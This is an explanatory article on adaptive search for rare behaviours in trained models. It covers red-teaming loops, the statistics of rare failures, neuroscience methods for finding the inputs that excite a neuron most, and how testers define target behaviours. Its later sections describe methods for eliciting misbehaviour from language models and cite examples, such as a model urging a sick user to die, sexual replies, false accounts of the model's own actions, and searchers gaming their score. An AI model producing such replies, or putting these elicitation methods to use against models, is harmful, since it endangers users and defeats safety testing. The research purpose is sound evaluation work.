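# Adaptive input search for finding unexpected behaviours in trained models

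## What adaptive input search is and why fixed tests miss rare behaviour

Adaptive input search is a way of testing a trained model in which the result of each test helps decide what to test next. The usual alternative is a fixed test set, a list of inputs chosen in advance that stays the same however the model responds. Testers use adaptive search to look for unexpected or rare behaviour, such as a chatbot encouraging self-harm or answering an English question in Russian. Engineers use the same idea to look for situations where a collision-avoidance system fails, and neuroscientists use it to look for images that excite a particular cell. AI developers use it for red teaming, which means deliberately trying to make a model misbehave to find its failures.

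### The loop

An adaptive search repeats four steps.

1. **Propose.** The searcher, which is an algorithm or another model, proposes an input.
2. **Run.** The tester runs the target model (the model under test) on that input and records the response.
3. **Score.** A judge, which may be a rule, a person or a further model, decides whether the response shows the behaviour, or how strongly. A test that shows it is a hit.
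4. **Update.** The searcher adds the score to its record and returns to the first step.

*ProbeLLM* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) expresses this as a sampling rule. The next input comes from a policy π(x | H_t), where H_t is the record of the first t inputs and their outcomes, and a policy is any rule for choosing an input given the record. With a fixed test set, the policy ignores the record and takes the next input from a list. Random sampling also ignores the record, but draws each input from a distribution, ideally one that resembles real use.

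*Evaluation-as-Search* (Khairy, Hosseinkashi and colleagues, 2026) is a small example from Microsoft that tests assistants that answer questions about meeting transcripts. One language model plans the search by picking the kinds of reasoning to test next, such as remembering who said what or listing every item on a topic. It uses only past questions, scores and coverage statistics, not the transcript. A second model turns each plan into a question that a participant might plausibly ask, and a filter removes questions that are unnatural or that the transcript cannot answer. The judge gets the transcript, the question and the answer, but not the searcher's reason for choosing the question. It grades the answer from 1 to 5 for faithfulness and for completeness, and a grade of 3 or less on either counts as a hit. Each search runs for twenty rounds of ten questions.

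On five transcripts, with three runs each, 7.1% of the adaptive questions were hits, compared with 4.5% when all 200 questions were generated in one go beforehand. Keeping the rest of the system but choosing the kinds of reasoning at random gave 2.9%, so a fixed list from a capable writer is a serious baseline. The adaptive and random versions did about equally well in the first round, but by round fifteen the adaptive one had found 3.5 times as many failures, as we would expect if feedback explains the improvement. Some of the hits will be the judge's mistakes, since about 15% of its alarms on a separate set of answers were false. These failures are also common. Even the random version found one in about every 35 questions, whereas the behaviour that worries a developer most may occur thousands of times less often.

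### The arithmetic of rarity

Suppose a behaviour occurs in a fraction p of responses to inputs drawn from a stated distribution, called the reference distribution. One test misses it with probability 1 − p, and n independent tests all miss it with probability (1 − p)^n. If the rate is 1 in 100,000, a thousand tests will all miss the behaviour about 99% of the time, but a billion uses of the same model would produce about 10,000 cases. Such a gap between testing and use is realistic. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, put typical evaluation sets at hundreds to thousands of queries and the traffic of deployed language models at billions a day.

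Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates the chance that a test suite produces no failures, for a range of suite sizes. In the table below, 520 is the size of AdvBench, a much-cited list of adversarial prompts, and 2,100 is the size of the largest of the eight test suites Kaur reviews.

| True rate | 520 tests | 2,100 tests | 10,000 tests | 100,000 tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
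| 1 in 100 | 0.5% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 59.4% | 12.2% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 94.9% | 81.1% | 36.8% | under 0.1% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.5% | 97.9% | 90.5% | 36.8% |

Fixed tests are adequate for the case in the top row. If a behaviour occurs once in a hundred responses, 299 independent prompts are enough to bring the chance of missing it below 5%, without adaptive search. Fixed tests start to become inadequate a row or two further down, where the behaviour is rarer.

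The same formula can be used to calculate how common a behaviour could still be after a clean result. Setting (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. Any higher rate would have produced at least one hit with more than 95% probability. Statisticians call this 95% upper bound of about 3/n, for n tests with no hits, the rule of three. Hanley published it in 1983, and *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* recommends it to surgeons who might otherwise call a technique safe because nothing has gone wrong yet. For a clean run on 520 prompts, the bound is 0.57%, or 1 in 174, so the behaviour could still be more than 500 times as common as in the 1-in-100,000 case.

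Even this modest bound depends on conditions that test sets often fail to meet. The tests have to be independent, but benchmarks tend to contain many variants of a few templates. By Kaur's figures, if each template has 25 variants and their outcomes correlate at only 0.1, a set of 520 prompts carries about 29% as much information as 520 independent prompts, equivalent to roughly 150. The judge also has to notice the behaviour when it happens. Finally, the bound applies only to the distribution that supplied the tests. A model could fail on a kind of input that is rare in the benchmark but common in use, so passing every test would not limit its failure rate in use. Kaur found that prompts in two public benchmarks resemble one another about three times as closely as they resemble ordinary chat queries, though a benchmark of attacks might still resemble real attacks.

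Random sampling from realistic inputs directly addresses the distribution problem. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, took ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed, cut each off after a user's message, and had an unreleased OpenAI model write the next reply. The share of bad replies is an estimate of how often users will encounter them. After GPT-5.4's release, the team's graders flagged harassment in about 63 of every 100,000 replies and self-harm content in about 4, which gives an idea of how rare tracked misbehaviour already is.

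But the same arithmetic applies to random sampling. Williams and colleagues wanted at least ten instances in their sample before relying on an audit to spot a new kind of misbehaviour. With about 700,000 replies, they could rule out only kinds more common than about 1 in 35,000. They note that a catastrophic failure occurring once in 10 million conversations would probably not appear among a million simulated ones. By the formula, the chance of missing it is about 90%.

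An adaptive search tries to avoid this problem by testing where p is higher than average. If it finds nothing, the rule of three doesn't apply, because its tests are not independent draws from the reference distribution. In Kaur's example, an expert who sends a hundred probes, adjusting each one based on the last, has run one trial rather than a hundred. A second trial would mean starting from scratch with a different operator or random seed.

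### Chance in the input and chance in the response

The rate p depends on two sources of randomness. Users send different inputs, and a language model normally samples its response, so the same input can produce different responses. To separate the two, Jones and colleagues define the elicitation probability of an input x as the probability that a response sampled for x shows the behaviour. The rate p is the average elicitation probability over the reference distribution.

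Two models can show a behaviour at the same rate of 1 in 100,000 but differ in which inputs trigger it. In one model, 1 input in every 100,000 triggers the behaviour every time, and the rest never do. In the other, every input has a 1-in-100,000 chance of triggering it. Adaptive search could help greatly with the first model by finding the inputs that trigger the behaviour. It wouldn't help with the second, because all inputs are equally likely to trigger the behaviour and only repeated sampling will produce a case.

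Real models show both patterns at once. In *PosteriorBench*, Xun, Johnson and colleagues (2026) sampled 50 million responses to each of 20 real user prompts from a small open model, Qwen3.5-0.8B. Asked what "get sandbagged" means, the model swore in about 1 response in 18,000 and mentioned goblins in about 1 in 42,000. A tester who read a few dozen answers would almost certainly see neither. The rates of unexpected behaviour also depended heavily on the prompt. Chinese characters appeared in 10% of responses to a question about the Tokyo Skytree's mascot, but in only 0.35% of responses to a request for a presentation on image generators.

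Testers who take one response per prompt therefore misjudge some prompts. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) reports that a single response from Meta's Llama 3.1 8B agreed with the majority verdict of twenty on 92.5% of prompts, and that three responses raised the agreement to 95%. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) reports that 81.7% of prompt-model pairs showed no failure in three responses, while several failed all three times. This concentration of failures in some pairs is encouraging for input search, but the 81.7% is weaker evidence of safety than it looks, because an input with a 10% elicitation probability produces no failure in three samples 73% of the time.

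Small elicitation probabilities also add up over many inputs. If a model receives inputs x_1 to x_n and gives one response to each, the probability that the behaviour appears at least once is 1 − (1 − p(x_1)) × … × (1 − p(x_n)), where p(x_i) is the elicitation probability of x_i. If a million inputs each have an elicitation probability of one in a million, this probability is about 63%. Jones and colleagues use the largest elicitation probabilities in a small test to forecast the risk in a much larger deployment.

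### Three questions to keep apart

A tester may want to know whether a behaviour exists, which inputs bring it out, or how often it occurs. These questions need different evidence, and a good answer to one can be a poor answer to another.

Safety engineers have long drawn a similar distinction. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) covers methods for testing machines such as self-driving cars and aircraft in simulation, and sorts the work into three tasks. Falsification looks for any disturbance that makes the system fail. Most-likely failure analysis looks for the most probable failure under a model of the environment. Failure probability estimation computes the overall probability of failure. These tasks closely match the tester's questions, but someone who asks which inputs bring out a behaviour usually wants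 the whole range of them, not just the most likely ones.

One input that reproducibly triggers a behaviour proves that the behaviour exists, but no number of tests that fail to trigger it can prove that it doesn't. For a language model that samples its words, it hardly makes sense to ask whether a behaviour is impossible, since almost any sentence has some tiny probability. The practical question is whether some plausible input triggers the behaviour with a probability above a given threshold.

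A hit does little to answer the other two questions. *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024) points out that a falsification method often settles on one failure, perhaps the likeliest or the worst, and misses the others. The hit rate of a search also doesn't measure how often failures happen in ordinary use. The 7.1% in the meeting study covers only questions that a planner chose as likely to cause trouble, and the employees who use the assistant will ask other things. The method in *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (2023) instead estimates the probability of failure, and finds individual failures, including the most likely, in the process.

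### What the searcher can see and how it chooses

With black-box access, a tester can only send inputs to the target model and observe its outputs. White-box access adds the weights (the numbers that training sets), the activations (the values inside the network as it processes an input) and the gradients (how the output would shift if the input or the weights changed slightly). Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that these allow stronger attacks, but outside auditors have mostly had to work without them. Access can also be intermediate. If a developer exposes only the probabilities that the model assigns to each word, a tester can calculate the chance of one specific response in a single pass instead of sampling thousands of times. Black-box and white-box searches both work on current models, and Chowdhury, Laidlaw and colleagues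 (2026) used one of each in *WeirdChat* to build a catalogue of odd behaviours.

Running and judging the target model costs money, so many searchers use a surrogate, a cheaper model that predicts the target's responses or scores on untested inputs. A surrogate fitted to 200 results might make rough predictions for 100,000 candidate prompts. An acquisition function then uses these predictions to rank the prompts by how useful each would be to test. It might rank first the prompt with the highest predicted chance of a hit, or the one with the least certain prediction.

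Those two preferences pull against each other. Exploitation means testing where hits have already occurred, and exploration means testing where little is known. A searcher that only exploits will collect a hundred versions of its first discovery, while one that only explores makes no use of what it has found. A common compromise is the upper confidence bound, or UCB, which adds a bonus for neglect to the observed success rate. In the meeting study the score for a kind of reasoning d is

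UCB(d) = m_d + c × √(ln N / k_d)

where m_d is the rate of hits so far (near misses count half), N is the number of tests overall, k_d is the number spent on d, and c sets the weight of exploration. Take c = 1, as Khairy and colleagues did, and suppose 100 tests have gone by. A kind of reasoning with 4 hits in 40 tests scores 0.10 + 0.34 = 0.44. One with no hits in 5 tests scores 0 + 0.96 = 0.96, so it ranks higher. At hit rates this low the bonus swamps the record of success, which may be part of why removing the UCB scores made no statistically significant difference (6.2% against 7.1%).

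Rare behaviour makes exploitation harder still, because a searcher with no hits has nothing to exploit. The searcher needs a score that shows how close each test came to a hit. Engineers testing collision avoidance can use the distance by which two aircraft missed each other, and Corso and colleagues describe how such a measure steers the search towards less safe situations long before anything collides. Many behaviours of language models have no equivalent score. As Xun and colleagues observe, an agent either tries to hack a website or does not. Without a graded score or some prior idea of where to look, the search begins as random sampling and needs about 1/p tests on average to get its first hit, where p is the probability that a single test triggers the behaviour.

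## How neuroscientists search for the inputs that excite a neuron most

Neuroscientists who study vision have a graded score, which testers of language models often lack. A neuron in the visual cortex fires faster for some images than for others, so its firing rate shows whether a new image excites it more than the last one did. The neuron takes the place of the target model, images are the inputs, and the firing rate is the score, so the search needs no judge.

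The search is hard because there are so many possible images. Even a greyscale picture of 64 by 36 pixels has 2,304 adjustable values, while a recording session has time for only a few thousand images. For decades researchers chose their test images by hand. These choices rested on intuition, earlier findings and luck, according to *XDream* (Xiao and Kreiman, 2020). Choosing by hand led to some classic discoveries, such as Hubel and Wiesel's finding that cells in V1, the first visual area of the cortex, respond to edges at a particular angle. But a neuron might respond more strongly to an image nobody thought to try.

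Two newer approaches use the neuron's responses to choose the images. In one, researchers fit a surrogate model to recorded responses and search for the images that excite the model most. In the other, they test each new batch of images on the neuron itself and use its responses to choose the next batch.

### The inception loop

Walker, Sinz and colleagues (2019) used the surrogate approach with five mice in *Inception loops discover what excites neurons most using deep predictive models*. Their inception loop has four steps.

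1. **Record.** On the first day the team showed each mouse 5,000 different photographs, plus another 100 that appeared ten times each, and recorded more than 2,000 neurons in V1.
2. **Fit.** Overnight they trained a deep neural network to predict every neuron's response to any image, allowing for where the mouse was looking and whether it was running.
3. **Optimise.** They searched the network for the image with the highest predicted response from a chosen neuron. They called this image the neuron's most exciting input, or MEI.
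4. **Verify.** Over the following days they showed the MEIs to the same neurons and compared the responses with those to other images.

The repeated photographs in the first step show how noisy the neurons are. A neuron's response to the same image varies from one showing to the next, and no model can predict that variation. The network achieved 77.8% of the accuracy that the noise allowed.

The third step solves an optimisation problem:

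x* = arg max f(x), subject to mean(x) = m and contrast(x) = c

Here f(x) is the chosen neuron's predicted response to image x, and x* is the image that makes this response largest. The mean is the average pixel brightness, and the contrast is the standard deviation of pixel brightness. Without a limit on contrast, the search could raise the predicted response just by increasing the contrast of the same pattern.

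Gradient ascent is a way to find x*. It starts from random noise and computes the gradient ∇f, which has one entry per pixel: the amount by which the predicted response would change if that pixel became slightly brighter. It then moves every pixel a small step in the direction that raises the response, and repeats:

x_(t+1) = S[x_t + η × ∇f(x_t)]

where η is the step size and S rescales the image to the required brightness and contrast. Ding, Tran and colleagues (2026), in *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields*, a later study from many of the same researchers, rescaled after every one of 1,000 steps. Walker and Sinz rescaled only once, at the end, which solves the problem less exactly, since the best pattern at one contrast may not be the best at another. Both teams averaged the predictions of four networks trained from different random starting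 points, and both used blurring to suppress fine speckle. A pattern that exploits a quirk of one network is unlikely to raise the average of four.

For comparison, the team fitted a linear model, in which the predicted response is g(w·x + b). The vector w holds one weight per pixel, w·x is the sum of each pixel's value times its weight, b is a constant, and g is an increasing function. Among images of equal contrast, the predicted response is highest for the image that has the same pattern as the weights, bright where they are positive and dark where they are negative. Neuroscientists call this pattern the linear receptive field. In textbook accounts of V1, it looks like a Gabor patch, a few blurred parallel stripes. The MEIs instead had sharp corners, checkerboards and curved strokes.

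The MEIs also worked better in the living animals:

| MEI compared with | Neurons | MEI response higher | Significantly higher | Significantly lower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear receptive field | 750 | 569 | 228 | 10 |
| Best Gabor patch | 150 | 131 | 93 | 2 |
| Best of 5,000 photographs, cropped to the MEI's outline | 150 | 114 | 52 | 11 |
| The same photograph, uncropped | 150 | 102 | 62 | 11 |

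These figures probably overstate the advantage for a typical V1 neuron. Walker and Sinz picked the 150 neurons in each mouse for which the deep network most outperformed the linear model, choosing only from cells that responded reliably and that both models predicted reasonably well. The last three comparisons also come from a single mouse. Still, the results show that an image optimised entirely inside a surrogate can excite a real neuron more than strong alternatives do. The team could not be sure this would happen, because an MEI can be unlike any photograph in the training data.

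An MEI shows which input excites a neuron most, but not how the neuron responds to other inputs. When the team used MEIs as linear filters to predict responses to other images, the predictions were worse than those from ordinary linear receptive fields.

### Activation maximisation and fooling images

The optimisation step came from machine learning, where researchers call it activation maximisation. Erhan, Bengio and colleagues described it in a 2009 technical report as a way to visualise what units inside an artificial network respond to. Researchers don't need a surrogate for an artificial network, because they can compute its gradient directly.

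Unrestricted searches of this kind tend to produce images that make no sense to people. Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2016), in *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks*, explain that the set of possible images is so large that it includes many "fooling" images, which excite a unit without resembling anything it learned to detect. Researchers first dealt with this by adding hand-made preferences to the search, such as a preference for smooth images. Nguyen and colleagues instead limited the search to images from a generator, a network that turns a list of numbers, called a code, into a picture resembling a photograph. They searched for the code

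y* = arg max [h(G(y)) − λ‖y‖]

where G(y) is the generated picture, h is the unit's activation, and the last term, with a small weight λ of 0.005, discourages extreme codes. The resulting pictures of candles, lawn mowers and other objects looked almost real.

Pictures synthesised from scratch to excite a unit can reveal more than a collection of photographs. If a unit responds to a photograph of a lawn mower on a lawn, the grass might be irrelevant, but if grass also appears in the synthesised picture, the network has probably learned to use it. However, Nguyen and colleagues found no correlation between how strongly a picture excited a unit and how recognisable it was, so a picture that excited the unit more wasn't necessarily more informative.

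### Searching on the neuron itself

The second approach searches using the neuron's own responses, without a surrogate. *Evolving Images for Visual Neurons Using a Deep Generative Network* (Ponce, Xiao and colleagues, 2019) applied it to neurons in awake macaque monkeys. The method, later named XDream, combines an image generator with a genetic algorithm, which improves a population of candidates by a process modelled on natural selection. It starts with a set of random codes. The generator turns each code into an image, and the experimenter records the neuron's response as that image's score. The algorithm then combines the codes that scored best and makes small random changes to produce the next generation. It needs only one score per image and no gradient. The evolved images excited the neurons more than large numbers of natural images did.

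Xiao and Kreiman compared XDream with a brute-force search of the whole of ImageNet, a collection of more than 1.4 million photographs. Showing that many images to a living neuron is impractical, so they used units in artificial vision networks as stand-ins. XDream had 10,000 presentations, in 500 generations of 20 images. For a unit trained to recognise goldfish, the best of 10,000 random photographs scored 30.67, the best in all of ImageNet scored 40.55, and XDream's final image scored 72.42. Across samples of 100 units per layer, XDream significantly beat the best ImageNet picture in 26 of the 28 network layers tested. The exceptions were early layers in two of the networks. In random search, each tenfold increase in the number of photographs raised the best score by roughly the same small amount.

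This comparison combines two advantages of XDream, which learned from its results and could also produce images more extreme than any photograph. In *NEvo*, Tang, Salehi and colleagues (2026) come closer to isolating the benefit of learning from results. They evolved text prompts for a video generator and scored the videos with a model of human brain responses. Genetic search beat random search over the same kind of prompts by about half a standard deviation (Cohen's d = 0.46), a moderate gain that is much less dramatic than the goldfish result. The gain is only in predicted responses, since the team hasn't yet shown the videos to people.

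Real neurons are noisy, so Xiao and Kreiman repeated some of their tests with simulated noise. The genetic algorithm still beat random search in four of five layers. Another algorithm, which estimated the gradient from small differences between scores, had beaten the genetic algorithm in the deeper layers without noise, but with noise it often failed to find good images. Language models that sample their responses are noisy too, so a tester who compares search algorithms on noise-free scores could easily pick the wrong one.

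Researchers can query a surrogate without limit and compute its gradients, but its predictions may be wrong far from its training data. A direct search avoids this problem because every score is a real response, but it uses up scarce recording time. Xiao and Kreiman suggest combining the two approaches.

### How the generator shapes the result

A generator keeps the search among plausible images, but it also limits what the search can find. Wang and Ponce (2026), in *Neuronal tuning aligns dynamically with object and texture manifolds*, measured this effect by running two searches on the same neurons at the same time. One used DeePSim, the family of generators that XDream uses, and these tend to produce textures without coherent objects. The other used BigGAN, which produces realistic pictures of objects. They recorded from macaques in V1, the intermediate area V4, and the posterior inferotemporal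 cortex (PIT), which lies further along the pathway for recognising objects. They mixed images from both searches at random so that changes in the animal's attention or the recording would affect both equally.

A search succeeded if it raised the firing rate significantly above that of its first two batches:

| Brain area | Successful texture searches | Successful object searches |
|---|---|---|
| V1 | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
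| V4 | 37 of 38 | 20 of 38 |
| PIT | 67 of 106 | 65 of 106 |

V1 neurons guided a search every time when given suitable images, but a researcher with only the object generator might have concluded that they cannot guide one. The object generator's first images excited neurons more than the texture generator's in all three areas. That higher starting point makes a further rise harder to achieve, but it doesn't explain the gap, because the texture images finished ahead in V1 and V4. Choosing a generator by its first batch of images would have led to the wrong choice for those two areas.

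In PIT, the two searches often reached equally strong responses with very different pictures. For one site, the texture search ended with a brown curved surface and the object search with a bird on grass, whose neck had a similar curve. Wang and Ponce argue that such neurons respond to local features that both generators can reproduce, rather than to whole objects. To test this, they mapped which parts of each picture best accounted for the firing. The two maps from the same site had a median correlation of 0.13, compared with 0.004 for maps from different sites. The difference is statistically clear, but the same-site correlation is still low and leaves most of the pattern unexplained. The two generators also differ in architecture, training and code length, so the study can't show which difference matters.

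Stopping a search too early can also mislead, because it can look as if more of some feature always produces a stronger response when the response actually peaks a little further on. After some of the object searches, the researchers varied the final picture in 10 to 20 directions and plotted the responses. When the search had raised firing strongly, 52% of the curves that showed a clear effect were bell-shaped and 12% only rose or only fell. After weaker searches, 25% were bell-shaped and 36% only rose or only fell.

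Wang and Ponce also ran both searches on artificial networks. The texture generator drove units more strongly than the other generator in every layer they tested, even the final one, which classifies objects. PIT neurons showed no such preference. Artificial units are therefore an imperfect guide to neurons, and XDream's success rates on them may not carry over to the brain.

### Twenty exciting inputs instead of one

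If two generators can lead to different pictures that excite a neuron equally, a single optimum doesn't fully describe what excites it. Ding and colleagues deliberately looked for a varied set of pictures. They showed mice 5,100 photographs, using 4,500 to train the surrogate, 500 to decide when and how to train it, and 100, repeated ten times each, to test it. After finding a neuron's MEI, they synthesised 20 varied exciting inputs (VEIs), making them as different from one another as possible while keeping each one's predicted response to at least 85% of the MEI's.

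The search started from 20 copies of the MEI with different random noise added, and minimised

L = (1/20) × Σ max(0.85 − r_i / r_MEI, 0) − λ × min d(x_i, x_j)

where r_i is the predicted response to image i, r_MEI is the predicted response to the MEI, and d is the distance between two images in pixel values. The first term penalises an image only while it falls short of 85%: an image at 80% adds 0.05 to the sum, and one at 90% adds nothing. The second term rewards distance between the two most similar images in the set. Rewarding the average distance instead would have let the set split into a few clusters of near-duplicates. For each neuron, the team used the largest λ at which all 20 images still met the threshold.

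The researchers first tested the method on simulated cells for which they already knew which images were most exciting. In Hubel and Wiesel's classification, a simple cell responds to stripes at a particular angle and position, while a complex cell tolerates shifts in position. The search correctly returned 20 nearly identical images for simulated simple cells and shifted versions of the stripes for complex ones.

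In the living mice, the VEIs produced an average of 75% (± 3 points) of the MEI's response across 500 neurons in eight animals, compared with the 85% the surrogate had predicted. In a separate analysis, only 18.4% of individual VEIs were significantly below the 85% mark, but with 20 noisy repeats per image, many shortfalls would go undetected. The team's power analysis estimated that the typical VEI produced between 64% and 73% of the MEI's response. The surrogate therefore somewhat overestimated the responses, though its images were still very effective.

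Ding and colleagues tested whether almost any image close to the MEI would excite the neuron as well as the VEIs did, using control images that were closer to the MEI than any of the VEIs. Random alterations of the MEI produced only 55% of the response to the VEIs, and natural images similar to the MEI produced 63%. The search had therefore found particular ways to change an image without losing its effect. Retraining the surrogate, changing its architecture or using a different synthesis method led to similar VEIs, so they weren't peculiar to one network.

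To see how often natural images have the same effect, the team used the surrogate to screen 41 million crops from photographs. Only 0.006%, or about 1 in 17,000, had a predicted response of at least 85% of the MEI's. By the rule of three, a researcher would need about 50,000 random crops for a 95% chance of including at least one. Showing them would take over 12 hours at the experiments' pace of about 0.9 seconds per image. The rate also varied widely between neurons. For 63% of them, the team found at most 20 such crops, a rate of no more than 1 in 2 million. At that rate, a random search with the same chance of success would take about two months of continuous viewing.

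The 85% level slightly overstates the advantage of the synthetic images, since they fell short of it themselves. Lowering the level to 64%, the bottom of the range for a typical VEI, raises the proportion of natural crops that reach it to 0.17%, or about 1 in 590. Such crops are still rare, and their measured responses might also fall short of the predictions.

The varied images also showed that, in many neurons, one part of the receptive field (the region of the image that affects the neuron) required a fixed pattern, while the other accepted any patch of a particular texture. A single MEI could not have revealed this. Ding and colleagues then made new images with this structure, which produced 86% of the response to the original VEIs, compared with only 31% for images made by using texture across the whole receptive field.

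### Applying these methods to trained models

A tester could adapt the inception loop to a language model almost step by step. The tester would run the target on a few thousand prompts, score the responses, fit a surrogate to the scores, use the surrogate to find prompts with high predicted scores, and run the best ones on the target. Some surrogates, such as Gaussian processes, also estimate how uncertain each prediction is.

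The results are much weaker if the chosen inputs are never tested on the real neurons. Lad, Franke and colleagues (2026), in *Letting the neural code speak*, used surrogates of macaque neurons to pick the most and least exciting of 1.2 million photographs for each cell. A language model described what the exciting ones had in common, and an image generator made new pictures from the description. For 96.1% of V4 neurons, the new pictures had a predicted response above the 95th percentile for natural images, whereas random photographs did so for only about 10%. This shows that short descriptions can capture much of what the surrogate has learned. But the team checked the pictures only on the surrogate, so any mistake it made about the real neurons would affect the test as well as the search. *Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types* (2025) notes that models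 trained on natural videos predict responses to other natural videos well but struggle with synthetic stimuli, which optimisers tend to produce. Even with a good surrogate, the selected inputs will usually score somewhat lower than predicted when measured, because the search favours inputs whose scores the surrogate happens to overestimate. Reporting the predicted and measured scores side by side, as Ding and colleagues did, shows readers how large the gap is.

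Testers can also search for varied inputs to a trained model. For example, a tester could make the prompts in a set as different as possible while requiring each to have a predicted elicitation probability of at least 20%. Twenty rewordings of the same request would add little variety to the set. If the successful prompts suggested a general pattern, such as long conversations about a particular subject, the tester could write new prompts that fit the pattern and others that break it, and run both on the target. Using more than one generator would reduce the risk of concluding that the target behaves safely when the generator just can't produce the prompts that elicit the behaviour.

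In some ways the tester's job is easier than the neuroscientist's. The tester can copy a language model, reset it and run it on millions of prompts without fatiguing it. With white-box access, the tester can also compute gradients on the target itself and may not need a surrogate. But gradient ascent is harder with text, because words can't be changed in small steps the way pixel brightness can. Plausibility may also matter more to a developer who wants to know what ordinary users will encounter than to a neuroscientist, who can learn from an MEI that no mouse would ever see.

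The larger difference is that neurons give a graded score. They respond at least a little to many images, and those weak responses guide the search. But if a thousand prompts all score zero, a surrogate fitted to them will predict zero everywhere, and a genetic algorithm will have no better candidates to breed from. One possible graded score for prompts is the probability that the model assigns to a harmful reply it did not give.

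Neuroscientists also choose their target before the search begins. XDream can maximise any numerical score that depends on the image and can be computed during the experiment. A tester looking for unexpected behaviour may not know what score to define. For example, a search that scores replies for encouragement of self-harm could run through hundreds of replies in the wrong language without flagging any of them.

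## Defining the behaviour, the inputs and the scoring

A search can find a behaviour only if the tester's definition covers it and the allowed inputs can trigger it. Before starting, the tester has to decide what counts as the behaviour, which inputs the search may try and how to score the responses. A better algorithm can't make up for a poor choice, and a powerful search can make the effects of some poor choices worse.

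WeirdChat, a catalogue of model behaviours published in July 2026, illustrates these decisions. Chowdhury and colleagues, mostly from the research lab Transluce, searched six open-weight models (which anyone can download): DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Gemma 4 31B, Inkling, Nemotron 3 Ultra and two versions of Qwen3.6. They looked for harm to users, inappropriate or illicit behaviour, harmful or illegal advice, misinformation, and false accounts of what the model had done. Each input was a single user message, and a judge model scored each response yes or no. The catalogue contains more than 1,300 patterns of behaviour and 175,000 transcripts. In one, a model answers a question about grout cleaner with a sexual advance. In another, a model tells a sick user that dying is the loving thing to do for their family.

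### How narrowly to define the behaviour

The narrowest way to define a behaviour is as an exact string. Li, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents*, call this string elicitation. The tester picks a response y and looks for a prompt x that makes the target produce exactly y. This needs no judge, because a computer can compare the two strings. If the tester can see the target's word probabilities, log p(y | x) also provides a graded score, even for responses the target would almost never produce. But paraphrases don't count, so a search for one sentence encouraging self-harm would ignore every other way of encouraging it.

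A broader definition describes what the response must do and accepts any wording. The simplest rubrics in Li and colleagues' work pair a question with an answer. For example, a response might count if it says that veins look blue because of deoxygenated blood. WeirdChat's rubrics are longer and use a series of yes/no questions to reach a verdict.

A rubric may need several questions to handle replies like the one to the sick user, which recommended suicide but also gave a crisis-line number and suggested seeing a therapist. *BLOOM-WILT*, an automated auditing tool, defines self-harm encouragement in one sentence, as encouraging self-harm or suicide "instead of help". Read literally, that definition could exclude this reply because the reply also offered help. A rubric can avoid the problem by including a question about whether the reply recommends self-harm anywhere, and counting a yes regardless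 of what else the reply contains.

Some behaviours are hard even for people to define. Schwettmann (2025), in *Scalable Oversight and Understanding*, gives the example of sycophancy, since people disagree about where agreeableness ends and sycophancy begins. Transluce's tool Docent turns an informal description into a detailed rubric that experts can criticise. The rubric lets them see exactly what they disagree about, though it doesn't settle the disagreement.

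A precise definition of misbehaviour can still be useless. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, give the example of defining it as any response containing the word "hibiscus". A more realistic problem arises when misbehaviour is defined as complying with a list of requests, and some of those requests don't breach the policy they were meant to breach. Chu and colleagues wrote 160 requests intended to breach AI companies' usage policies, and reported that attacks using the political ones succeeded against GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 more than 80% of the time. Chouldechova and colleagues compared the ten political requests with OpenAI's policy and judged that complying would clearly violate it in one case, might violate it in seven and would not in two.

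The definition may also have to cover what led to the behaviour. Some of Li and colleagues' searchers learned to write prompts that told the target to repeat the desired words. These prompts scored well but revealed almost nothing. *BLOOM-WILT* deals with this by telling its judge to lower the score when the tester's messages directly ask for the behaviour.

### Which inputs to allow

Arbitrary strings are the widest input space for a text model. *RareTrap*, the method in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026), draws short strings that mix characters from different scripts and make no clear request. The models often identified the string as unreadable, and even named a sensible response such as asking for clarification, but then kept writing. Some invented a task, and some repeated a phrase until they hit the length limit. A search restricted to sensible messages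 would miss this failure. The failure might matter to a developer whose system sometimes receives corrupted text, but it is little guide to how the models behave in ordinary conversations.

Most testers want inputs that a user might plausibly send. One way to steer a search towards them is to add a fluency term to the score. Leaving out a further term that rewards variety, Li and colleagues' score for a prompt x is

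log p(y | x) + β × log p(x)

where p(x) is the probability that a language model gives to the prompt itself and β sets how much fluency matters. Suppose a string of gibberish produces the response 90% of the time but has a probability of 10^−60, while a natural question produces it 1% of the time and has a probability of 10^−40. With β = 0 the gibberish wins. With β = 1 the score is the log probability of the whole exchange, and the question wins easily.

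A fluent prompt can still be uncommon. The WeirdChat prompt that made DeepSeek-V4-Flash reply in Russian is a readable English question about an overcrowded lifeboat, but it has labelled blocks for the scenario and the task. Few people write chat messages that way, though a developer's template might look similar.

A search over single messages also can't find behaviour that needs a long conversation or a particular system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model). OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) shows how much the system prompt can matter. ChatGPT had begun to fill its metaphors with goblins and gremlins. Responses written under an optional "Nerdy" personality, which worked through a system prompt, made up 2.5% of all responses but contained 66.7% of the goblin mentions, or about 78 times as many mentions per response as in the rest of ChatGPT. A search that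 varied only the user's message under the default settings could still have found goblins, but they were much rarer there.

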